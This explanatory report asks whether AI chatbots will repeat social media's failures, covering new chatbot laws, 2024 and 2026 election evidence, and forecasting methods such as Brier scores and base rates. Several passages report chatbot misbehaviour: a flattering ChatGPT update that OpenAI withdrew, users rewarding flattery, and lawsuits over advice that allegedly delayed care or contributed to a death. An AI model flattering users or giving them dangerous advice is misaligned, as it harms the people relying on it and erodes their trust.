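- **August 2026.** OpenAI introduced teen accounts, eleven months before most of Adam's Law applies.

Lawsuits and bad publicity probably prompted these changes more than enforcement did, although the companies also expected the statutes. Companies can reverse voluntary changes, as Meta did with its American fact-checking programme, so the statutes may matter most for keeping protections in place after public attention fades.

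### What the rules leave out

Adults get much less protection than children. SB 243 requires a protocol for suicide and self-harm for users of all ages, but the rules in Adam's Law on memory, notifications and time limits apply only to minors. Adults' main protection is the chance to sue, and several are suing OpenAI over delusions or dependence.

The new laws also do little about persuasion. The risk assessments in Adam's Law cover only children, and only physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, privacy and discrimination. They would not cover a chatbot that moved millions of adults a few points towards one party. Europe's ban on manipulative techniques might not apply either, because in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues the most persuasive approach was to offer facts and evidence. An American law restricting which political opinions a chatbot may defend would raise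 the question about speech that Judge Conway left open.

The new rules also mostly don't cover everyday inaccuracy, but someone who suffers a serious injury can sue. A Florida pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In another case, parents allege that their daughter, who had epilepsy, died after ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her medication (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

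These plaintiffs have medical records, a chat log and an injury worth suing over. A voter who misses a deadline because of a chatbot's mistake is also harmed, but a lawyer is unlikely to take her case.

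## How accurate were earlier forecasts about information technology?

The claim that chatbots will repeat the failures of social media is a forecast, and enough time has passed to check some similar earlier ones. Those forecasts were right more often about what companies would do and what software would show users than about how voters would respond. The examples here are few and well known, so they can't give a reliable success rate.

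### Filter bubbles and YouTube

In his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, the activist Eli Pariser argued that personalised feeds and search results would increasingly show people what they already agreed with. He gave no figure for how many people this would affect or how completely, so his forecast could mean anything from slightly fewer opposing views to almost none.

Social media feeds do lean toward users' own politics. Nyhan and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that the median American Facebook user got about half of what they saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and about 15% from people and pages on the other side. That 15% is enough to make the stronger claim, that feeds cut most people off from opposing views, look wrong. On X, the ranking may even favour posts that users disagree with.

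In March 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci warned in the *New York Times* that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st ...". After she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies, the site had begun to offer her white supremacist videos.

The YouTube studies that Budak and colleagues reviewed found little evidence that this happened to ordinary viewers. However, some of the most cited data come from 2020, and YouTube had announced in January 2019 that it would recommend less "borderline" content, so the researchers were measuring a slightly different site from the one Tufekci described. If a company fixes its product in response to a warning, later measurements will make the warning look mistaken.

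### The 2024 elections

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years, based on a survey of about 1,500 experts and policymakers. It said AI was amplifying distorted information that "could destabilize societies". Many people took this as a warning about that year's elections.

The ranking had a deadline but no measure of severity. A critic could point to the wars of those two years, and a defender could reply that misinformation had made the wars worse.

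*Misinformation reloaded* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) had already argued that such fears were overblown and that existing research suggested modest effects at best. It answered three common arguments for alarm.

- **More misinformation.** False stories are already plentiful and free, yet most people see few of them. Demand limits how much misinformation people consume, so extra supply should make little difference.
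- **Better misinformation.** Photoshop could already produce convincing fakes, and AI can improve reliable news too. Reliable news is so much more common that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much to tip the balance.
- **Personalised misinformation.** AI makes a tailored message cheaper to write, but the sender still has to pay to reach the target.

They acknowledged that most of their evidence came from rich democracies and that they had set aside the mistakes chatbots make when answering ordinary questions. Their forecast included no number or date, but a large and obvious effect on an election would have counted against it. Simon and Altay later applied the same argument to elections in *Generative AI and elections*.

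After the American election, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 uses of AI in a *WIRED* database covering elections around the world. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they reported finding no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. Each of the 39 deceptive items would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI.

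The best-known fake was a phone call in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact reported that the man who made it said it took 20 minutes and cost $1. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher who teaches at Harvard, told PolitiFact that AI had not driven two of the major false stories before the general election, one about immigrants eating pets and the other about the government's response to two hurricanes.

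Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a wave of misinformation, so they were partly judging their own prediction. The database was also incomplete, since another list had 133 entries. And a count of fakes doesn't measure their influence, because one fake that millions of people believed could matter more than the other 77 combined. But the Alan Turing Institute reached a similar conclusion when it studied that year's European elections, finding almost no evidence that AI had affected them, according to VICE.

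The sceptics were therefore right about 2024, though perhaps not entirely for the reasons they gave. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that consultants, influencers and others who made political content with AI tended to use it in obvious or promotional ways, to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputations. If those concerns explain their restraint, it might end once voters get used to AI. A report carried by the Social Science Research Council warned that campaigns' restraint might not last into the 2026 midterms.

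### The 2026 midterms

By May 2026, researchers at Wesleyan University had found 33 political advertisements made or altered with AI, which had cost about $20 million to run. By early September, the count had risen to 164, and spending to just under $80 million, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). By 11 October, there were 220 advertisements, which had cost $137 million, according to Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026).

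Shuham (2026) reports in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* that the project estimated spending at $50,000 for the 2024 elections. Spending had grown about 2,700-fold in two years. Both figures are rough, because no federal law requires campaigns to disclose that they used AI, and 69% of the advertisements found by September did not disclose it.

One of the main targets was James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. An advertisement from his opponent, Ken Paxton, showed him defacing a Bible with a crayon and saying that God was non-binary. Talarico won by 12 points, the first Democratic victory in a Texas Senate race in 38 years (Mesa, 2026, *How Talarico beat Musk's millions in Texas*). Republican candidates and groups had sponsored 80% of the AI advertisements identified by September, and the party lost heavily across the country.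 *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) described Republicans' plans to keep experimenting with such advertisements.

The midterms were a better test of the sceptics' argument than 2024 was. Kapoor and Narayanan had said that distribution was the limiting factor, and this time campaigns paid for distribution. Simon and colleagues had expected political advertising to keep having small effects regardless of how the ads were made, and nothing in the results contradicts this.

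But an election result is a crude measure of an advertisement's effect. Suppose the AI advertisements moved one voter in a hundred from Talarico to Paxton. Talarico, who won by 12 points, would have won by 14 without them, and nobody could tell from the result. The same shift would have made him lose a race he was otherwise going to win by one point. The advertisements may also have helped him, since he used them to argue that Paxton was lying, and labelled one of his own "Made by humans, not AI". AI advertisements almost certainly did not decide the midterms as a whole, but they may have had some effect.

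Some experts told CNA that the main harm may instead lie in deeper divisions and lost trust (*Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, 2026). In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the law professor Nate Persily said he was less worried that fakes would fool people than that politicians would dismiss real recordings as fake. Kapoor and Narayanan had called the same danger real in 2024, while rejecting the broader alarm, so this concern may not be just a retreat to a claim that is harder to test. Testing it would require a record of how readily people believed genuine recordings before AI fakes became common.

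The midterms also brought evidence on the chatbot mistakes that Simon and colleagues had set aside. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an audit in which chatbots and AI search summaries correctly answered about 92% to 95% of questions about how to vote, but did worse in Spanish. A separate survey found that 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the election. If each of them had asked one question about how to vote, around one adult in 200 would have got a wrong answer. That is too few to matter in most races, but the number would grow as more people ask.

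### Warnings that proved right

After Facebook changed its feed in 2018, its data scientists warned that the ranking rewarded false and divisive posts. They named the settings responsible and sometimes estimated how much changing them would help. Facebook's tests later supported several of their claims.

Facebook's staff had a much easier task than someone forecasting an election, because the company could measure within weeks what a setting did to the feed. Their larger worry was that the ranking was making politics itself more hostile, and researchers still haven't settled whether it was. The record may also make the staff's forecasts look more accurate than they were, because a whistleblower who wants to show that a company ignored good advice has little reason to copy memos whose predictions failed.

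In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (2024), Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders predicted, without inside information, that AI companies would "be pressured to embed ads in conversations" and that chatbots funded by advertising would face the same incentives as social media. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT about two years later.

The prediction that chatbots would carry advertisements was right but not very risky, since Microsoft had already put some in its Bing chatbot in 2023. The claim about incentives was only partly right, because longer conversations aren't always profitable. Another fear was that users would be unable to tell whether a chatbot had mentioned a product because the product's maker had paid. OpenAI says advertisers don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and outsiders have no good evidence that they do.

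Several of their other predictions had mixed results. They thought AI was starting to repeat the cycle in which a few platforms became dominant, but ChatGPT still had strong rivals in late 2026. They expected companies to make it hard for users to move the information a personalised assistant had about them to a competitor. Chatbots now remember a good deal about their users, but most people can still switch fairly easily. They found it "easy to imagine" that governments would be no quicker to control AI than they had been to control social media, but American states were quicker, at least where children were concerned.

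### Are these fears just another panic?

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that people have repeatedly raised alarms about new tools for making fakes. In 1912, after photographers learned to retouch pictures, an American bill would have made it a crime to edit a photograph without the subject's consent. In 2019, OpenAI held back its GPT-2 language model, partly for fear that people would use it to produce misinformation. Commentators again predicted a flood of fakes in 2023, when Meta released LLaMA, a much more powerful model. Researchers found no sign that either model had persuaded voters on a large scale.

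Amy Orben tried to explain why such fears keep returning in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). One of her examples is a 1941 study in which a doctor reported that more than half of the children she examined were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Orben describes a cycle with four stages:

1. A new technology becomes popular, especially with the young, and adults blame it for things they were already worried about.
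2. Politicians come under pressure to respond, and ask scientists whether it is harmful.
3. Scientists start almost from scratch, asking the questions they had asked about the previous technology and making many of the same mistakes.
4. Before they have a useful answer, another technology arrives and everyone's attention moves to it.

People who think current fears are exaggerated often cite this history. Simon and colleagues, for instance, group the alarm about AI with earlier moral panics. The history is a good reason to distrust a claim that rests only on how new and popular a technology is.

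But Orben's cycle shows that researchers often failed to find out whether a technology was harmful, which doesn't mean it was safe. Nobody proved in the 1940s that radio crime dramas were harmless to children; people started worrying about television instead. Lists of past panics are also selective, because people stop calling an alarm a panic once research confirms it. For example, doctors were right about cigarettes, and their warnings are now rarely listed with the fear of radio.

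Technologies also differ in ways that affect the danger. Every child who listened to a radio drama heard the same thing, while a companion chatbot answers each child personally and may remember what the child said last month. Someone who knew only the history of radio would have no reason to expect the attachment that Kirk and colleagues measured in their trial.

Orben herself doesn't treat the history as a reason to wait, and later proposed with Matias that researchers start testing remedies on less evidence.

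### Which forecasts did well?

The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) added another warning in October, a month before the midterms. The table compares it with seven of the forecasts above.

| Forecast | Made | How precise it was | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pariser: feeds will enclose people in bubbles | 2011 | No number or date | Right about a tilt, wrong about isolating most people |
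| Tufekci: YouTube radicalises viewers | 2018 | "May be one of the most powerful" | Little support for ordinary viewers |
| Facebook staff: certain settings spread false and divisive posts | 2018–2020 | Named the settings, sometimes with percentages | Largely right about posts, unsettled about politics |
| Simon and colleagues: AI will have modest effects on misinformation | 2023 | Clear direction, no number | Right so far about elections |
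| World Economic Forum: misinformation is the top risk | January 2024 | Two years, but no measure of severity | Impossible to score |
| Schneier and Sanders: chatbots will carry advertisements | 2024 | Named the practice, no date | Right |
| Social Science Research Council: campaigns may drop their restraint with AI | After the 2024 election | Named the 2026 midterms | Right |
| The Fulcrum: AI could be one of the biggest threats to the midterms | October 2026 | Named the election, but not what a threat would do | Impossible to score |

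The most clearly successful forecasts predicted what a company or campaign would decide, or which posts a ranking formula would favour. The forecasters knew what the people involved stood to gain, and anyone could later check whether the predicted advertisements had appeared. Forecasts about voters are harder because they depend on how many people see something, how much it persuades them and what they would have done otherwise, and researchers seldom have good figures for any of these.

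The sceptics' record on voters is good but may be slightly misleading. Most new technologies don't visibly change the result of most elections, so someone who always predicts a small effect will usually be right but will miss the exceptions. Simon and colleagues gave reasons that others could test, which makes their success more informative than that of someone who makes the same prediction every time. But two election cycles are limited evidence, especially when AI was improving quickly. Their argument also applies less to long conversations with a chatbot, which moved opinions by several points in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

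Four of the eight forecasts were too vague to score easily. Two can't be scored at all, and readers have to decide what the other two, by Pariser and Tufekci, meant before judging them. None of the forecasters in the table gave a probability, so nobody can tell whether they were too confident. The Fulcrum's headline about AI throwing the midterms into chaos said only "could be", so it would have looked prophetic if the chaos had come and was not wrong when it didn't.

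## How can one forecast which failures will repeat?

To forecast whether a failure of social media will repeat with chatbots, one can work out what caused it, check whether the same causes are present, and estimate the probability that a clearly defined event will happen by a set date.

1. **State the failure.** "Social media went badly" is too broad. "Outside researchers could not get data on what users saw" is specific enough.
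2. **List the conditions that produced it.** A condition belongs on the list only if things would probably have gone differently without it.
3. **Check each condition for chatbots.** It may be present, absent or present only for some products, such as companion apps.
4. **Write a question with a date and a test.** People who disagree about chatbots should still be able to agree on whether the answer turned out to be yes.
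5. **Take a base rate.** This is how often the outcome occurred in a reference class, a set of similar past cases.
6. **Adjust it.** Move the number up or down for known differences, and write down the reason for each move.
7. **Score the forecast** once the date has passed.

The number should come late in the process, because someone who picks it first will have little trouble finding conditions to support it.

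### How to score a forecast

In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score weather forecasts that came with probabilities. In its usual form today, the Brier score for one forecast is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
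|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose someone thinks an event has a 20% chance. If she says 20%, her expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, where lower is better. If she exaggerates her confidence and says 0%, it is 0.20, and if she hedges and says 50%, it is 0.25.

A single score is weak evidence of skill, since a forecaster who said 10% may have been unlucky. If one of ten questions turns out to be yes, a forecaster who said 10% every time gets an average score of 0.09, one who said 1% every time gets 0.098, and one who said 50% every time gets 0.25.

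The person who said 10% every time may know only how often such things happen, and nothing about the individual questions. A forecaster therefore shows skill only by beating someone who always gives that base rate.

### Choosing the past cases

Social media is only one case, because Facebook, YouTube and TikTok operated under the same laws and sold the same kind of advertising. Older products add cases, but they are less similar to AI chatbots.

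| Product | Early public warning | Major action in the United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 1950: large studies link smoking to lung cancer | 1998: settlement with most of the states | 48 years |
| Leaded petrol | 1924: workers handling the additive die | 1973: federal rules begin to phase out lead | 49 years |
| Car design | 1965: Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* | 1966: federal safety law | 1 year |
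| Social media and teenagers | 2017: Molly Russell's death | 2026: Meta's settlement with the states | 9 years |

The gap for cars looks short because it is measured from the publication of a bestselling book. Some doctors had been calling for padded dashboards and seat belts since the 1930s, and counting from then would add about three decades.

Tobacco, lead and cars all did physical damage that doctors could count. Cigarettes also changed little between 1950 and 1990, so a forty-year study of smokers still applied to the cigarettes on sale when it ended. Chatbots change within months, and there is no blood test for dependence on them. Tobacco, lead and car companies also didn't sell speech, so the First Amendment protected at most their advertising. These cases are a poor guide to how long the science of chatbots will take, but a better guide to how companies behave when a fix is expensive.

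Each case also resembles chatbots in a different respect. Tobacco companies held damaging research that outsiders could not see, and chatbot companies may do the same. Cars are more like chatbots when it comes to testing, because anyone can buy a car and crash it, just as anyone can test a chatbot. Tobacco should therefore get more weight in a forecast about secrecy, and cars in one about product testing.

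### Harms that were greatly reduced

Spam once looked as if it might ruin email. In 2004 Bill Gates predicted that the problem would be solved within two years. Spam still makes up roughly half of all email, but filters keep most of it out of people's inboxes.

Spam was manageable for several reasons. Most people recognise it when they see it, and they train the filter each time they click "report spam". An email provider can block a message without waiting for a new law. It also earns nothing from the spam it delivers and loses users if too much gets through.

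Meta's scam advertisements show how much the last of these reasons matters. Detecting a fraudulent advertiser is technically similar to detecting a fraudulent email, but Meta was earning billions of dollars from the advertisers it suspected.

Blocking known images of child sexual abuse is another partial success. In 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which turns a picture into a digital fingerprint that stays nearly the same if someone resizes or recolours the picture. Child protection organisations keep lists of fingerprints of confirmed images. When a user uploads a picture, the platform compares its fingerprint with those lists and can block a match within seconds.

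The law was clear because these images are illegal and have no constitutional protection in the United States. Nobody had to debate which images counted, because a trained person had already looked at each one on the list, and no mainstream company wanted them on its service. However, the method stops only copies of known images, so it misses new abuse and most AI-generated pictures. A platform also can't run it on its servers if messages are end-to-end encrypted. American companies still report millions of suspected cases a year.

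Some chatbot problems resemble spam. A wrong polling date, for example, is easy to check, the company gains nothing from it, and engineers can correct it without anyone's permission. Flattery is different because many users like it, and the company may benefit when they do. Replies to people in crisis fall in between, because almost everyone agrees on the goal, but software can't identify a suicidal conversation by matching it against a list.

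Leaving out the successes would badly bias a forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new technologies have caused serious alarm 100 times. In 30 cases the harm went unresolved for decades, and in the other 70 the problem was fixed or the alarm came to nothing. Suppose also that people remember 80% of the lasting failures but only 10% of the other cases. They would remember 24 lasting failures and 7 other cases, so a forecast based on memory would put the rate of lasting failure at about 77% instead of 30%.

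| | All alarms | Alarms that people remember |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting failures | 30 | 24 |
| Fixed or came to nothing | 70 | 7 |
| Share that were lasting failures | 30% | 77% |

A forecaster who drew up a reference class from memory would start at 77% when the true figure was 30%. A company's lobbyist might make the opposite mistake, listing spam, the millennium bug and old moral panics, and start at 5%. It is safer to choose a rule for which cases to include before looking at how they ended.

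### A worked forecast: will researchers get chatbot data?

Outside researchers' lack of data contributed to several of social media's other problems, and the same could happen with chatbots. In testimony for a Canadian Senate study, Stanford SPIRALS (2026) warned that nobody can know how common chatbot harms are without independent analysis of a broad sample of conversations. The question to forecast is therefore whether a US federal law enacted by 31 December 2029 will give independent researchers access to chatbot usage data.

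Each of the main terms needs a definition.

- **Enacted** means that the bill has become law, even if its duties start later.
- **Independent researchers** work for neither the company nor the government.
- **Access** means that someone must provide the data once a project meets the law's conditions. Permission for an agency to set up a scheme is not enough.
- **Usage data** means records of how real people use a chatbot, such as anonymised conversations or totals calculated from them.

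A bill before Congress shows why these definitions are necessary. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced, would require yearly independent audits of chatbots. Under the bill, the Federal Trade Commission "may" let qualified researchers study anonymised, aggregated audit data, and "shall" give them some material on request, including statistics on audit findings and anonymised case studies of safety incidents.

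If the question had been only about "chatbot data", the answer would probably have been yes because of that bill. But the auditors would test chatbots through their own accounts, without needing anyone's real conversations. Researchers would learn how often a chatbot failed a test, but not how many teenagers had talked to it about suicide.

The 2023 version of the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* would require platforms to supply data for research projects approved by the National Science Foundation. Researchers who did not get all of the data could go to court. But the bill applies only to services that have at least 50 million monthly American users and mainly let people interact with what other users post, so it would not cover ChatGPT.

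It might still apply to a chatbot inside a social media app, such as Grok on X. The 2023 text excludes private messages "between users", and lawyers could argue over whether a chatbot is a user. A forecaster should decide in advance how to count such cases, for example by counting a law only if its text or an official rule explicitly includes conversations with chatbots.

Two further bills would have the government itself study chatbots. A House bill would order a long-term federal study of chatbots and minors' mental health, according to the Office of Representative Guthrie's *H.R. 7757, The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act Section-by-Section*. A bipartisan Senate bill would also tell federal agencies to study the subject, as Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) reported.

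| Proposal | What it offers researchers | Would it count? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE KIDS Act | Audit results and summaries of incidents | No |
| PATA | Platform data for approved projects | Only if it covered chatbots |
| KIDS Act | A federal study of minors | No |
| Bipartisan Senate chatbot bill | Federal studies of children | No |

#### The base rate

A common starting point for estimating the chance of something that has never happened is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has not occurred in *n* years, the rule puts the chance that it occurs next year at 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). After 20 years without a law giving researchers access to platform data, the rule puts the chance of one passing in the next year at 1/22, or about 4.5%.

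For three years, multiply the chances of going without a law in each:

21/22 × 22/23 × 23/24 = 21/24

The chance of at least one such law is therefore 3/24, or 12.5%. In general, the chance over the next *m* years is *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1).

As far as the public record shows, platforms went 20 years without a federal transparency law in the U.S. Senator Chris Coons released a draft of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA) in 2021 and introduced it in 2022, according to Tech Policy Press' *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate*. He reintroduced it in 2023. The U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025) went to the Commerce Committee in December 2025, and PolicyRisk's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* lists no roll-call votes on it.

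But the 20 years are less informative than they look, because PATA did not exist for most of them, and Congress can hardly have rejected an idea that few people were proposing. Other starting points give very different answers.

| Counting from | Years without a law | Chance over the next three years |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's launch, 2004 | 22 | 3/26 = 11.5% |
| Cambridge Analytica scandal, 2018 | 8 | 3/12 = 25% |
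| First draft of PATA, 2021 | 5 | 3/9 = 33% |
| ChatGPT's launch, 2022 | 4 | 3/8 = 37.5% |

The high figures at the bottom come mostly from Laplace's rule itself, which gives every event a 50% chance in the first year, before there is any data. That is much too high for an act of Congress, and four or five years of inaction are not enough to correct it. If the forecaster instead starts with a first-year chance of 1 in 11, the five years since PATA's first draft give 3/18, or about 17%, for the next three years. So 12.5% is a defensible starting estimate, though the lower first-year chance justifies it better than Facebook's age does.

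#### The adjustment

Congress is much more interested in the subject than it was for most of those 20 years. In June 2026 the House passed a children's online safety package 267 to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). In August a Senate committee unanimously approved its own Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The committee advanced four proposals that day, on addictive design and AI chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

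The two chambers still disagree about a duty of care, a general obligation on companies to protect young users, which senators consider essential and the House left out. A bill that passes one chamber can also stall in the other. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes a bill on AI-generated sexual images that passed the Senate in January but that the House had still not taken up in November. Senators were then hoping to attach other measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The main one would help victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms and does not deal with research.

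That is the main reason to forecast below the base rate. Congress may well pass something about chatbots by 2029, but none of the proposals above guarantees outsiders usage data. A federal study or audit would also let legislators say they have dealt with the evidence problem. Six senators introduced PATA in 2023 and two did in 2025, so it has not obviously gained momentum. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026) still describes it as a social media bill.

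Privacy will be a stronger objection to data access than it was for feeds. What someone tells a chatbot about her marriage is more sensitive than a list of the public posts she saw, so companies can oppose access on privacy grounds while appearing to be on the user's side.

It is easiest to make these adjustments in odds. The multipliers below are the author's illustration, and a reader who disagrees can replace them.

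| Step | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 to 7 | 12.5% |
| Congress is more active: multiply by 2 | 2 to 7 | 22% |
| No advancing bill is known to guarantee usage data: divide by 3 | 2 to 21 | 9% |

A second method gives a similar estimate. Suppose there is a 65% chance that Congress enacts any law on chatbots by the end of 2029, and a 12% chance that such a law includes a right to usage data. Multiplying the two gives about 8%, and a separate research law might add another percentage point. The agreement between the methods is only mildly reassuring, since the same person guessed both sets of numbers.

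A forecast of 9% will have a Brier score of 0.008 if no such law passes and 0.828 if one does. The unadjusted forecast of 12.5% would score 0.016 or 0.766. The adjustment therefore improves the score by less than 0.01 if no law passes and worsens it by about 0.06 if one does, so it should be based on more than intuition.

The forecast should also change as time passes. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to start again. If nothing has happened by the end of 2027, the base rate for the remaining two years falls to 2/24, or 8%. But if a committee approves a bill that requires companies to share usage data, the forecast should probably at least double.

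Researchers are more likely to get some data through Europe, where the Digital Services Act's access rules now cover ChatGPT's search function. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) gives OpenAI's deadline as January 2027, which fits the four months that Search Engine Journal (2026) reports. Early coverage put the deadline at the end of November 2026.

### What other forecasters expect

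Few published forecasts seem to cover everyday chatbot harms. The closest recent ones are about disasters and government intervention. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records on earlier questions) in May and June 2026.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Some who expected a later date argued that companies' voluntary restraint takes the place of government action. Social media companies also offered voluntary restraint for years.

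Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order did not count, because the question was about a model's first release and these models were already out. Many people would call the order a government restricting an AI model, but the institute could exclude it without an argument because it had written the test beforehand.

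The panel also estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050, superforecasters 70% and the general public 35%. Experts thought that if such an event occurs, there is a one-in-four chance it will come by 2031. Multiplying the two expert figures gives roughly 16% by 2031, though medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

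This is useful for forecasting new laws, because a disaster on that scale could get a stalled bill through Congress in weeks. It is less useful for most of the harms that chatbot critics worry about. Fifty suicides spread over five years and a dozen companies would probably not count as an event, and neither would a slow rise in loneliness.

### Six failures and what to watch

The table applies the same method to six failures of social media. Each indicator is an event that would suggest the failure is *not* repeating, and the percentage is the author's illustrative estimate of how likely that event is.

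| Failure | Conditions behind it | Evidence that it will repeat | Evidence that it won't | Early indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed harm | Almost everyone exposed; users affect one another; effects build up over years | Young people who don't use chatbots are becoming rare | Researchers can run trials on one user at a time | By the end of 2028, someone publishes a randomised trial that changes chatbot use for six months or more (60%) |
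| Closed data | Companies hold the logs and choose what to publish | Conversations are private, and no US law gives researchers a right to them | Users can donate complete logs; EU law partly covers ChatGPT | By the end of 2027, researchers confirm that they have received non-public ChatGPT data under EU law (30%) |
| Engagement incentives | Advertising pays for use; some fixes reduce use | Users reward flattery; ChatGPT now carries advertisements | Long conversations are expensive; many customers are businesses | Advertising makes up less than a quarter of OpenAI's revenue in the last yearly figures it publishes before 2029 (75%) |
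| Late law | Legal immunity, free-speech limits and difficulty proving injury | Companies are challenging state laws in court | States have already passed laws, and immunity may not apply | At the end of 2027, Adam's Law is in force and no court has blocked its main duties (55%) |
| Weak enforcement | Small penalties; companies assess themselves; no dedicated regulator | New laws still rely heavily on companies' own assessments | Lawyers and state attorneys general have recent practice | By the end of 2028, a chatbot company has to pay at least $10 million for breaking a rule written for chatbots (40%) |
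| Neglect of diffuse harms | Each person loses little, so nobody sues; parties disagree about content | New laws concentrate on children and self-harm | Outsiders can test accuracy cheaply and publish the results | By the end of 2028, a US state makes companies publish tests of how accurately chatbots answer questions about voting (10%) |

Disputed harm is the failure that more research alone is least likely to prevent. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that a Google Scholar search for "social media" returned more than 1.5 million publications since 2020, yet the field still had no consensus on the largest questions. The indicator of whether this failure will repeat is therefore a longer trial, not more papers.

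The evidence on whether law will again arrive late has changed fastest. American state legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). That rate of roughly 16% is a poor base rate for an obscure bill in Congress about research data, because most of a state's success with a popular child-safety measure won't carry over.

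If it passed, the SAFE KIDS Act would enforce safeguards differently from the past. It sets a penalty of $1,000 per user for each required safeguard a company fails to provide. The penalty would grow with the number of users, so a company with a million child users could owe $1 billion for a single missing safeguard. With social media, by contrast, staff at Meta could compare an expected fine with expected revenue and find the fine smaller. Napoli and Adi would presumably still object that no agency exists mainly to enforce such rules.

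The neglect of diffuse harms looks like the failure most likely to repeat. It happened because no one had enough at stake to sue or lobby. The same is true for chatbots, and few people are trying to change that.

We won't learn much from scoring these six forecasts alone. Even if every percentage is exactly right, the expected average Brier score is 0.20, not far below the 0.25 that anyone could get by saying 50% each time. The questions are also related, since a Supreme Court ruling that a chatbot's words are fully protected speech could block Adam's Law and make penalties under similar laws less likely. A better test would have several dozen questions, preferably including some about spam-like problems that companies will probably fix.

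### How far does the comparison hold?

*Generative AI regulation can learn from social media regulation* points out that AI companies face accusations of political bias much like those social media companies faced over ranking. It recommends some of the same remedies, including researcher access and oversight boards. But similar complaints can have different causes, so the comparison is useful for forecasting only to the extent that the conditions match.

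The best reason to expect chatbots to do better than social media is that responsibility is clearer. When a feed shows a false post, blame is divided among the person who wrote it, the friends who shared it and the company that ranked it. A chatbot's reply comes from one company's product. This clarity, which feeds never really had, should help courts, journalists and the company's own engineers.

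The best reason to expect worse harms from chatbots than from social media is that a chatbot can affect one person more than a feed can, since it can respond to that person's specific objections at any hour, for months. If the harms per user are larger, the modest average effects that researchers found for social media are the wrong starting point for a forecast. Nobody else sees the conversation either, so friends can't challenge a strange idea in it as they might challenge a strange post on Facebook.

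Optimists and pessimists about AI on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk of catastrophe by leaving society less time to adapt. It may also raise the risk of smaller harms, because a model can change noticeably in the ten months before most of Adam's Law takes effect. PATA would allow a year to set up its research programme, so even a researcher who applied on the first day might get data about a model that nobody uses any more.

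But fast development also lets a company repair a fault quickly, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering update within days. AI also speeds up some research. A language model can sort a million donated conversations by topic, which would once have taken a large team of readers years. On balance, speed probably helps with faults that show up in a single reply and hurts with effects that take years to appear, because the product will have changed several times before anyone can measure them.

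Rapid change also makes the forecasts themselves less reliable. Laplace's rule assumes that the chance of a law passing each year is unknown but constant. That assumption is tolerable for Congress and social media between 2004 and 2020, but much weaker for AI, which could put large numbers of people out of work or cause a frightening accident before the end of 2029. A forecaster can allow for this by keeping probabilities away from 0% and 100% and revising them every few months.

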